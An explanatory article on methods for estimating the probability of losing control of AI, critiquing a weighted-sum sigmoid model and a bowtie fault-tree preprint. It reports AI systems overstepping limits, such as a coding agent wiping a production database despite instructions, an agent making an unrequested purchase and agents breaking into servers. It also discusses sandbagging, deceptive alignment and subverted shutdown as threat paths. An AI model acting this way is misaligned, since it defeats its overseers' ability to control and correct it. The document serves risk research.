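# Estimating the probability of losing control of AI from model capabilities and safeguards

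## What is being estimated, and from which parts

In the AI safety literature, loss of control is a state in which an AI system acts outside effective human control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. There is no record of past cases from which to estimate its probability, so several groups of researchers have built models that derive it from judgements of how capable an AI system is and how well its safeguards work. A safeguard is any control that prevents, detects or contains harmful action. It can be outside the system, such as a network block that keeps it off the internet, or inside it, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests.

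### Definitions and degrees of loss of control

Published definitions differ most on whether humans could regain control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of scientists, uses a narrower definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

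*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, compared the two wordings on real cases. In one, a coding system wiped a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision), bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. Read literally, the Code covers both cases, but the Safety Report's wording covers neither because people had no trouble regaining control.

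The newest authoritative definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Its September 2026 paper, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, defines loss of control as the inability of humans to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. This is close to the European wording. It does not mention recovery, so an incident that engineers end within days could qualify. The panel uses "severe" loss of control for something larger. Other authors differ over how capable the system must be. Some mean only superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

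To bring order into this, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. The authors placed these 12 on a graph with two axes: severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They then distinguished three degrees:

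- Deviation covers harm below about $1.4 billion that people can stop easily. The figure is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event from $1 billion upwards. None of the 12 scenarios falls here, and the authors do not count deviations as loss of control.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios belong here. In one of them an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. People pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal even then, and recovery is slow.
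- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

The graph is weaker evidence than it looks because its severity and persistence values come from the same dollar estimate, so it cannot separate a terrible but brief event from a milder one that nobody can stop. It does show that "loss of control" covers a wide range of outcomes, with scenarios running from about $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, a factor of roughly 18,000. If two modellers both report a 5% probability of "loss of control", one may mean a very bad year for one industry and the other may mean human extinction.

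### The event, the unit and the conditions

Even with the event settled, a percentage has no meaning until its author also states a unit and a set of conditions. The unit may be one deployment of one system, one year, or the whole period up to a date such as 2070. If the probability per unit is *p* and the units are independent of each other, the probability of at least one loss of control in *n* units is

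1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A risk of 1% a year comes to about 36% over the 44 years from 2027 to 2070. A risk of one in a million per deployment comes to about 63% over a million deployments. Both figures assume independence, which is doubtful in the second case because copies of one AI system share their flaws and usually their safeguards, so their failures tend to happen together. For the same *p*, the chance of at least one failure is then lower than the formula gives, but a failure that does occur is more likely to involve many copies at once.

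Conditions can change the estimate just as much. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI systems surpass human experts by 2070, a 20% chance of losing control of AI if they do, and no chance otherwise. The unconditional probability of losing control is then 10%. Both the 20% and the 10% are correct, but a reader who sees only one can easily mistake it for the other.

Public statements rarely give an event, a period, conditions and a probability together. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports an estimate by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic, of a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. The event and the period are clear, but the estimate as reported has no conditions, and extinction could also result from people misusing AI to make a pathogen, which is not loss of control. The same article reports a warning from Anthropic's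 chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI agents acting as a swarm could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spend more time on safeguards. He gives an event, a period and a condition but no probability, so his statement cannot be averaged with Coxon's or checked against it.

### A goal, a capability and an environment

Most accounts of how control could be lost share the same ingredients. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names them as a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The probability that all three are present is a product:

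P(goal) × P(capability, given the goal) × P(environment, given both)

A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with the intentions of the people who build or use the system. In its brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the UN panel explains that greater competence often reduces ordinary mistakes, but better planning can strengthen misaligned behaviour because the system pursues the bad objective more effectively. In existing systems, experimenters can observe propensity, which is how often a model tries to act against its developers' intentions, whether or not it could succeed.

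The capability condition is hard to define. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the abilities that the scientists behind that report had in mind: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans, and resisting shutdown. But Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities are necessary, which smaller skills make them up, or at what level they become dangerous. The European Code and the 2025 Safety Report both mention deception, self-replication and AI research, and the Safety Report adds persuasion and offensive hacking, among others. Anyone who enters a single value for "capability" into a model must therefore first choose a list of capabilities, and another modeller might choose a different one.

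Stix and colleagues divide the environment into deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the task and its setting, such as office correspondence or a power grid. Affordances are the means of acting on the world that the setting provides, such as internet access. Permissions are the authority to use those means without asking. Many safeguards restrict affordances and permissions, so an estimate based only on capability and safeguards already counts much of the environment under safeguards. The estimate must also account for the probability that the system has the relevant goal. A cautious modeller can set that probability to one and estimate only whether the system would succeed if it tried.

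The three-part product may leave out loss of control that doesn't begin with a misaligned goal. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction" with no misaligned goal behind it. On their account, solving the alignment problem would not bring the risk to zero, and a model that starts from P(goal) misses the malfunction route. They also argue that society is highly likely to encounter a threat of this kind eventually. That conclusion depends heavily on the lack of a time limit. With any constant yearly probability above zero, the cumulative probability approaches certainty over a long enough period, so the argument is little help in estimating the risk in a particular decade.

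### Capability limits, safeguards and safety cases

To show that a system is safe, a developer has to argue that at least one of the conditions fails. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail write such arguments as safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence that an AI safety case needs changes as systems improve.

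If a system is weak, its developer can point to a capability limit, meaning something the system cannot do, as a reason why it cannot cause loss of control. For example, a system that cannot carry out a network intrusion of many steps cannot hack its way out of a closed test environment, whatever its goals and however poor the monitoring. Testers can check such a claim fairly directly by setting the system hard tasks and seeing whether it fails. However, the system may be hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may understate its harmful capabilities.

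Once a system is capable of a dangerous action, its developer can no longer cite inability as a reason for confidence and has to argue that safeguards would stop it. After its agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI wrote that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems. Confidence that such models won't hack therefore has to rest on the quality of their safeguards.

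A test can show that a safeguard holds against the systems available at the time, but a safety case for the next system needs it to hold against a more capable one. The UN panel leaves open whether present safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The Singapore paper adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which makes the oversight itself harder for people to verify. Capability and safeguard quality are therefore not independent, and much of the difference between the risk models is in how they relate the two.

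### Where scientific assessments stand on likelihood

No large assessment gives a probability that a modeller could simply copy. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous", as quoted in The Korea Times. They judged that existing systems showed early signs of some relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable loss of control. According to Inside Privacy, they also said experts' views on the likelihood vary widely.

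That report was published on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), before the summer's incidents. Its statement about ambiguity has held up, but its statement about capability is a capability-limit argument based on an earlier generation of systems, and a modeller should not reuse it without new tests. The UN panel believes that all three conditions came together in a real system that summer. In presenting its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, however, the panel says that it does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control, and it declines to treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

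The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as already a major practical problem for safety testing, and as early warnings of loss of control. They list assessing loss-of-control risk among the research priorities, so how to estimate the probability is still an open question.

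### Input distributions and Monte Carlo simulation

When an input has no agreed value, a modeller can give it an input distribution, which lists the values that seem possible and how much weight each deserves. Modellers combine several input distributions using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, applies the model's formula to them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a distribution of the model's output.

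A deliberately simple model calculates the yearly probability of loss of control by multiplying the chance that a system makes a serious attempt by the chance that the safeguards fail against it. A modeller who knows very little might let each input lie anywhere between 1% and 100%, with as much weight between 1% and 10% as between 10% and 100%. Each input then has a median of 10%, and multiplying the two medians gives 1%. Simulating the model also gives a median of 1%, but the mean is about 4.6% because a minority of draws combine two high values. Both the median and the mean are fair summaries of the calculation. Nine in ten results lie between 0.04% and 23%, and one in eight exceeds 10%.

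The example assumes that the inputs vary independently. If a more capable system is both more likely to make a serious attempt and better at defeating safeguards, high values will tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where the two inputs always take the same value, the median stays at 1% while the mean rises to about 11%, and a quarter of the results exceed 10%. More rounds of simulation would make the arithmetic more precise but would not help to decide between the two versions.

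The spread in such a result can mix two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, which remains even when every rate is known. For example, a pump that fails once in a hundred starts may or may not fail today. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the rate itself, which might be one in a hundred or one in ten, and testing can reduce it. In the example above, the range from 0.04% to 23% is entirely epistemic, since the modeller does not know the true yearly probability. Even if the modeller knew it, whether the event happens in a given year would still be a matter of chance.

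The distinction affects the answer as soon as there is more than one attempt. If a safeguard fails at random in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one failure over ten attempts is about 40%. If a safeguard instead either always works or never does, and the modeller is 95% confident that it works, the chance of failure is 5% on the first attempt and still 5% over ten, because the first attempt reveals which kind of safeguard it is. A modeller who records only "5%" for both loses the information needed to convert a risk per attempt into a risk per year.

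## A model that subtracts safeguard scores from capability scores

The simplest way to combine capability and safeguards is to score each and subtract the safeguard score from the capability score. *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control* describes a model of this kind, which Francesca Gomez built in 2024 as a four-week project on BlueDot's AI alignment course. She presents it as an experiment, and it is small enough for a reader to follow every step from the input judgements to the final probability.

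Gomez wanted to put numbers on the policies, often called Responsible Scaling Policies, that require AI companies to strengthen safeguards as a system's dangerous capabilities increase. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had published a diagram of the idea, with a safe zone where safeguards are sufficient for the level of capability. Gomez's subtraction is a numerical version of that diagram, because it makes risk depend on how far capability exceeds protection.

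She defines loss of control as AI systems acting in ways humans can no longer influence, predict or stop, with potentially widespread harm. She adds that the effects could be hard or impossible to reverse, which makes hers one of the more severe published definitions. Her estimate is for one deployment of one AI model, with no time limit.

### How the calculation works

Gomez begins with statements of confidence. For example, a modeller might be 90% confident that the probability of a dangerous capability emerging in a deployed model is between 10% and 20%. Statements about safeguards have the same form but concern the probability that a safety claim is true, such as the claim that monitoring would catch an escape attempt.

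Each statement becomes an input distribution, and the confidence level sets how much of the probability falls within the range. If the modeller chooses a bell-shaped normal curve, 90% confidence in a range of 10% to 20% gives a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 50% confidence in the same range, the standard deviation rises to about 7 points.

Gomez then gives every capability and every safeguard a weight from 0 to 1 for its relevance to loss of control. She considers self-proliferation, a system's ability to spread copies of itself, more worrying than persuasion. For another risk, such as misuse by criminals, she would choose very different weights. The weighted sums are

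D = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

R = v₁S₁ + v₂S₂ + … + vₘSₘ

where D is the overall score for dangerous capabilities, R is the overall score for safeguards, each C or S is a value drawn from the corresponding distribution, and each w or v is a weight.

A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, converts the difference into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(D − R − T)))

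The threshold T sets the position of the curve, and k sets its steepness. Suppose k is 10 and T is 0.2. If D exceeds R by 0.2, the probability is 50%. If D exceeds R by 0.1, it is 27%, and if R exceeds D by 0.3, it is below 1%. Gomez's simulation runs this calculation 10,000 times.

Only the capability ranges in this calculation have an outside source: Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models. The evaluations did not include the confidence levels that Gomez's method needs, so she added these herself and labelled them random. She also chose the weights, T and k, and the safeguard ranges, which she based on what she had learned on the course. She describes the safeguard values as indicative and suggests that experts, or a team inside an AI company, could supply better ones.

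### Results for two scenarios

Gomez's first scenario combines 2024 capabilities with the safeguards she assumed for that time. The median probability of losing control is 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ per deployment, or about 1 in 60 million. The highest of the 10,000 results is 1.46 × 10⁻⁷, about 1 in 7 million, and the lowest is about 1 in 570 million.

In her other scenario, Gomez raised the capability ranges and left the safeguards unchanged, to represent several years of progress in AI with no progress in safety. The median rises to 0.145, about 1 in 7. Results range from 0.012 to 0.809, and half of them fall between 0.09 and 0.23. Gomez calls the assumption about safeguards pessimistic and expects any real change to be more gradual.

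The tiny figure for 2024 does not measure the risk from systems in 2026. Rerunning the model after the Hugging Face break-in would require new capability ranges, and also new safeguard ranges because several safeguards had just failed.

The 2024 figure comes from the shape of the curve far below its threshold, where nobody has any observations, so it is not a measurement of the risk in 2024. Researchers would need about 180 million independent deployments without a loss of control to show by observation, with 95% confidence, that a probability is no higher than 1 in 60 million.

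### The effect of the steepness parameter

The influence of k is easiest to see in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. On Gomez's sigmoid they are simply

ln(P / (1 − P)) = k(D − R − T)

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. Gomez's two medians correspond to log-odds of about −17.9 and −1.8. Halving k while keeping everything else the same halves both values, to about −9.0 and −0.9. The results below give the corresponding probabilities, along with those for twice the original k.

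| Steepness | Median with 2024 capabilities | Median with raised capabilities | Ratio of the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gomez's k | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.29 | about 2,300 |
| Gomez's k | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.145 | about 9 million |
| Twice Gomez's k | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.028 | about 100 trillion |

Halving k makes the 2024 figure nearly 8,000 times as high but only doubles the median for raised capabilities, so the comparison between the scenarios is no more stable than the separate figures. With Gomez's k, better capabilities multiply the median risk by about 9 million, but with half that k they multiply it by about 2,300, even though D and R are unchanged. The only conclusion that holds for both values of k is that better capabilities raise the risk.

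This also means that the range of results understates the uncertainty. In the 2024 scenario, the highest of the 10,000 results is about 83 times the lowest. That spread comes entirely from the distributions for capabilities and safeguards, because k is fixed. If k were uncertain by a factor of two, the range would be far wider.

T is just as hard to justify. Lowering it far enough to multiply the odds by ten would raise the 2024 median to 1.65 × 10⁻⁷ and the other median from 0.145 to about 0.63. On this curve, T is the gap between D and R at which loss of control is 50% likely, so choosing its value is making a factual claim. Gomez, however, describes T as a risk threshold that allows for different tolerances of risk. Two people who differ only in how much risk they will accept should get the same probability for the same system and then make different decisions. If T reflects risk tolerance,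 the more cautious person might set a different T and get a different probability.

Researchers in other fields can estimate such parameters from data. Heart surgeons, for example, use a model of this type to estimate a patient's chance of dying after an operation. It uses 17 facts about the patient, the heart and the planned operation, and statisticians fitted its coefficients to records of patients who had lived or died. No such records exist for loss of control. A modeller could instead ask experts for the probability at two values of D − R and draw the sigmoid through both points, which would determine k and T. But the experts would then have supplied the difficult part of the answer, and the model would only fill in the values between and beyond their two estimates.

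A steep curve also magnifies a problem in how the model handles uncertain capabilities. Suppose a capability has a 10% probability of emerging, and its full presence would add 10 to the log-odds. Gomez's sum multiplies the two and adds 1 in every draw. If the capability is either present or absent, the log-odds should instead rise by 10 in one case out of ten and stay the same in the others. Starting from her 2024 median, averaging the probabilities over those cases gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 800 times her figure, because nearly all of the average comes from the rare case in which the capability is present. Drawing presence or absence before applying the sigmoid would correct this, although capabilities that can be partly present would need a more detailed method.

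### Subtracting safeguards from capabilities

Even with the right k, the subtraction would need a common scale. In Gomez's model, both sides consist of probabilities, but of different things. A capability value of 0.4 is a 40% chance that a dangerous ability emerges, and a safeguard value of 0.4 is a 40% chance that a safety claim is true. It isn't clear why the second should offset the first, or by how much.

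Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, run into the same difficulty in an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe. They define a capability–control gap as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, institutions and technical systems to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They point out that normalising two unrelated indices to a range from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. The choice of scales and weights also changes the size of the gap and how quickly it seems to grow. They therefore use G only as shorthand for a question and put no numbers into it.

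For Sienicki and Sienicki, the subtraction is meaningful only if the modeller expresses capability as a demand on a particular safeguard, and the safeguard as its capacity to meet that demand. Both could be measured in time, for example. If an AI agent needs 40 minutes to copy itself to an outside server, and the monitoring team needs 10 minutes to notice and disconnect it, the team has a margin of 30 minutes. Both figures are in the same unit and concern the same event. However, the margin covers only one route to loss of control, so a full assessment would need many such comparisons. They accept this limitation and recommend separate requirements for different kinds of failure, since a single total can hide a critical gap behind improvements elsewhere.

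They also use a sigmoid of a weighted sum, much like Gomez's. They say that neither its form nor its coefficients are calibrated, and they treat the result as an illustrative score, whereas Gomez treats hers as a probability. Their version has extra terms that multiply pairs of variables, so the effect of one factor can depend on another. Similar terms in Gomez's model could give network monitoring more weight when the danger is hacking than when it is persuasion. But each term would need its own coefficient, and there would be no data to estimate those either.

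### Weights and offsetting

Gomez got the idea of using Monte Carlo simulation from a book by Douglas Hubbard, a consultant on measurement and risk who criticizes weighted scores. eWEEK's *Getting More Precise at Risk Assessment* (2003) reports his warning that a scale from 1 to 5, or from low to severe, is about as effective as a placebo. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post based on his work, extends the criticism to methods that weight several such scales. On an ordered scale, a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so adding such scores has no clear meaning. Gomez avoids this problem by starting from ranges of probability, but she keeps the weighted sum, which has other problems.

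Economists and statisticians have studied these problems in composite indicators, which combine many measurements into one score, usually to rank countries. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, showed that people usually choose weights to express importance, but in a sum the weights determine how much of one variable makes up for a loss in another. If one variable has twice the weight of another, gaining two units on the second always offsets losing one unit on the first. In a sustainability index that adds weighted scores, cleaner air could make up for a loss of drinking water.

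In Gomez's model, a strong safeguard can offset a dangerous capability even if it has no effect on that capability. Suppose self-proliferation has a weight of 1 and its value rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which adds 0.6 to D. Over the same period, the developer improves a filter that stops the system from manipulating users in conversation. The filter has a weight of 0.8 and its value rises from 0.2 to 0.95, which adds 0.6 to R. D − R and the probability of losing control therefore stay the same, although the system is now much more likely to be able to copy itself and the developer has done nothing to prevent that. A lower weight for the filter would reduce the offset, but several irrelevant safeguards could still add up to the same amount. Adjusting the weights cannot solve this because each one describes a safeguard's general relevance to loss of control, not its effect on a particular capability.

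Munda and Nardo describe one consistent way to set weights in a sum, which is to ask how much one score would have to change to make up for a change in another. For Gomez's model, experts would have to say how much more reliable monitoring must become to offset a rise in self-proliferation from 0.2 to 0.3. That is much harder than saying how important monitoring is, and some people would reasonably answer that no improvement would be enough. The method also requires exact scores, but Gomez built the model because the scores are uncertain. Experts could answer for imaginary systems with stated scores, but they would still have to believe that the same trade-off holds for every system.

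An input's weight does not by itself determine how much the input affects the result. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a statistical study of composite indicators, found that correlations between variables usually prevent developers from giving each variable the importance they intended, whatever weights they choose. How widely an input varies also matters. An input with a weight of 1 that varies only between 0.10 and 0.12 can move the total by 0.02, while one with a weight of 0.3 that varies from 0 to 1 can move it by 0.3, so the second input explains far more of the spread in the results.

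The way a modeller lists the capabilities can change the result. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that, with equal weights, a group that contains more variables has more influence on the total. In Gomez's sum, a modeller who splits hacking into finding weaknesses and exploiting them, and gives each part the old weight, can roughly double hacking's contribution to D without any change in the AI system. Stix and colleagues found that no agreed list of capabilities exists.

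Multiplying scores reduces the offsetting. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies scores for misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring, on the reasoning that risk requires all three. If any score is near zero, the product is also near zero, however high the others are. But each score is itself an average over several tests, so high results on some tests can still offset low results on others unless the evaluator selects the tests that fit a particular scenario.

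*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses a weighted geometric mean. It combines a safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100, as

s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

and lets the user set w. With a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, the result is 80 if w is 0, about 63 if w is 0.5, and 50 if w is 1. A higher result means a safer model. The weight is as arbitrary as Gomez's, but users can at least see what happens when they move it. According to the OECD handbook, geometric means make offsetting harder at low values without preventing it, so they are unsuitable where a gain on one side must never make up for a loss on the other. Neither of these two scores is a probability, and a product of scores is also different from a product of measured failure rates.

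### Gomez's own limits and her case for the exercise

Gomez acknowledges several of these weaknesses. She calls the subjective inputs the biggest limitation and says the model oversimplifies by comparing totals without linking specific capabilities to the safeguards meant to contain them. She suggests using Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each event depends on others, or safety cases with a probability attached to each claim. She would also replace some of her judgements with test results and incident data. The model does not estimate how bad the resulting disaster would be or how long it would last.

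Changing the inputs would not remove the dependence on k and T. The OECD handbook recommends testing a composite score with different weights, scales and ways of combining the variables, and reporting how much the results change. Gomez's model could include such a test by drawing k, T and the weights from distributions along with everything else. For the 2024 scenario, the resulting range would probably be too wide for its median to be useful.

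She argues for the exercise partly because it helps people locate their disagreements. People's overall views on catastrophic AI risk diverge widely, and they have little to discuss if they compare only their final estimates. With a model like hers, they can find out whether they disagree about which dangerous capabilities will emerge, how much each capability matters for loss of control, how well each safeguard works, or how much each safeguard matters. The final probability doesn't have to be right for the model to be useful in this way. The handbook defends composite scores on similar grounds, arguing that the lack of an objective way to choose weights doesn't invalidate them as long as the whole process is transparent.

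The sum suits this purpose because each input's contribution is separate, so two people can see which items account for the difference between their totals. They have to compare their probabilities and weights as well as the totals. If one person gives self-proliferation a probability of 0.3 and a weight of 0.9, and another gives it a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 0.3, both add 0.27 to D, even though the first thinks the capability is unlikely but very dangerous and the second thinks it is likely but not especially relevant. Gomez's list of possible disagreements should also include k and T, since two people who agree about every capability, safeguard and weight can still report probabilities thousands of times apart.

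## A model that multiplies the failure rates of safeguards

In Gomez's sum, a strong safeguard can offset a dangerous capability that it does nothing to contain. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries avoid this by tracing the routes to an accident and placing each safeguard only on the routes it can block. They multiply the probabilities along each route and then combine the results. A preprint posted in June 2026 applies this method to AI and estimates the probability of losing control by 2070 at about 1 in 8.

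### Fault trees, event trees and bowties

The method goes back to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study broke an accident down into smaller events, gave each event a probability, and combined the probabilities.

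A fault tree starts from the accident, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Causes are combined at gates: an AND gate requires all of them to occur, while an OR gate requires only one. Suppose an AI agent's network block fails with a probability of 10% and its monitoring fails independently with a probability of 20%. If the agent can escape only when both fail, the probability of an escape is 2%. If either failure is enough, the probability is 28%. The tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the accident, which engineers call minimal cut sets.

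An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as an agent's attempt to copy itself to an outside server, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. The tree uses each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it is needed. For a sprinkler, this is the chance that it fails when there is a fire, however long it stands idle between fires.

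Every probability after the first branch of an event tree is conditional. The analyst needs the chance that monitoring fails *given that the network block has already failed*, which equals monitoring's ordinary failure rate only if the two failures are independent. Modellers assume independence as a shortcut, but event trees don't require it.

A bowtie diagram joins the two trees, with the fault tree on the left, the top event in the middle and the event tree on the right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for losing control of a powerful AI agent. The causes on the left include rapid self-improvement, and the safeguards meant to prevent loss of control include limits on computing power. The consequences on the right include the agent acquiring new resources, and the safeguards meant to limit the damage include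 an internationally coordinated shutdown.

### Six paths to loss of control

The preprint fills in such a diagram with numbers. Its top event is the loss of human control over advanced AI with "autonomous strategic agency", and its period runs to 2070. Six threats lead to this event, each with two or three preventive safeguards. The probability of a path is

P(path) = b × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

where b is the base probability of the threat and each f is a safeguard's probability of failure on demand. These are the authors' central values and the path probabilities that follow from them:

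| Threat | Base probability | Safeguards and their failure probabilities | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | Sandboxing 60%, compute controls 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | Red-team tests and audits 50%, international governance 55%, compute controls 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | Corrigibility training 60%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
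| Loss of corrigibility | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, interpretability and monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, redundant kill switches 60%, compute controls 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | Access control and licensing 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Deceptive alignment means that a system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to accept correction, and interpretability is the study of how a system works internally. Compute controls limit computing power and the size of models.

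The six paths add up to 12.4%. Adding them is exact only if no two can occur together, which the authors assume. If the paths were independent instead, the total would be 11.8%. Strong overlap would lower the total more, and it is possible because a system that deceives its developers may also be the one that seeks power and resists shutdown. The fifth path also seems to include the same failure more than once in its product, because its threat is that a system has subverted its shutdown mechanisms, and two of its safeguards are shutdown mechanisms.

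The authors represent uncertainty by giving each input a triangular distribution, which has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. Its weight rises linearly to the most likely value and then falls linearly. For alignment techniques, the three values are 35%, 45% and 55%. The authors ran 1,000 rounds of Monte Carlo simulation and got a median of 12.8%, with 90% of results between 11.3% and 14.4%. The median is slightly above the total in the table because several threat ranges extend further above their most likely value than below it.

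They then moved groups of inputs to the ends of their ranges, one group at a time. Setting all six threat probabilities low gives 8.2%, and setting them all high gives 17.9%. Making alignment techniques more reliable lowers the result to 11.5%, and making them less reliable raises it to 14.1%, a change of about a tenth in either direction. The inputs for international governance and shutdown mechanisms move the result by 5% to 6% of its value, and those for access controls move it by about 4%.

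This doesn't show that alignment techniques are the most influential safeguard. The authors didn't test compute controls, which also appear on three paths. Moving compute controls to the ends of their range changes the result by about 11.5%, slightly more than doing the same with alignment techniques. The ranking also depends on how wide a range the authors chose for each safeguard and how many paths they placed it on.

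An error on the right side of the bowtie makes the outcome look milder. For each of six consequences, the authors multiply the probability of losing control by the failure probabilities of the safeguards that limit damage and by a severity between 7 and 10. They add the results to get 1.85, which they describe as the expected severity, on a scale from 1 to 10, once people have lost control. But their formula already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central values add up to about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds consequences that can occur together. Their conclusion that mitigation is effective in most scenarios therefore doesn't follow.

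### The sources of the inputs

An appendix gives a source or a reason for each number, but the authors note there that many of the sources contain no direct figure. They inferred a failure rate of 50% to 70% for sandboxing, which confines a system to a closed environment. They based this partly on a series of role-playing games in which a person playing a confined AI often talked another person, playing the guard, into letting it out. Such games provide some evidence about persuasion but very little about software isolation.

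Other inputs come from estimates of the final outcome. For the failure rate of alignment techniques, the authors cite the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for the risk from unaligned AI, and an expert survey with a median of 10% for catastrophe from misalignment. They later report that their result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak support because some of the same estimates went into the model.

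### Why the interval is too narrow

An interval of three percentage points is surprisingly narrow for a question about AI in 2070. The paper itself cites a set of expert estimates of the chance of losing control of superintelligent systems that runs from 10% to 80%. It treats the narrow interval as a sign of consistency, but warns that correlated failures could make its result too low.

The stated interval is narrow because the model draws all the inputs independently. Each path varies by roughly a fifth around its mean, but in most rounds a high value on one path offsets a low value on another, so the total varies by less than a tenth. The chance that six independent draws all fall in the lowest 5% of their ranges is about 1 in 64 million. For this reason, the joint low and high cases in the sensitivity analysis, 8.2% and 17.9%, lie far outside the interval.

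Yet one shared error could easily produce either case. The threat probabilities come from overlapping sources and from people who read each other's work. If those people expect AI systems to become dangerous sooner than they will, all six probabilities are probably too high, and if they expect it later, all six are probably too low.

A second calculation from the published ranges assumes the opposite extreme, that every input always sits at the same percentile of its range. The median is still 12.8%, but the 90% interval runs from 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide as under complete independence. The two assumptions are equally unrealistic, and the preprint doesn't show where between them the true dependence among the 23 inputs lies.

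A simpler dependence can be modelled without expert judgement. The diagram has 17 places for preventive safeguards but only 11 different safeguards, because four of them appear on more than one path. The simulation draws a new failure rate for each place, so in a single round alignment techniques might fail 37% of the time on one path and 53% on another, despite having the same name and range. Drawing one failure rate per safeguard in each round would widen the interval by about a fifth.

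The repetition matters more if a safeguard either works throughout the period or doesn't. Suppose alignment techniques have a 45% chance of not working at all. If they do work, three of the six paths close and the total drops to 6.6%. If they don't, it rises to 19.5%. The 12.4% figure is the weighted average of these two totals and would be the wrong estimate in either case.

### Safeguards that fail together

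Exact failure rates would not solve a second problem, which is that the multiplication also treats the failures themselves as unrelated. Take a threat with a probability of 20% and three safeguards that each fail half the time. If their failures are independent, the path has a probability of

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

If the safeguards always fail on the same occasions, it is

0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

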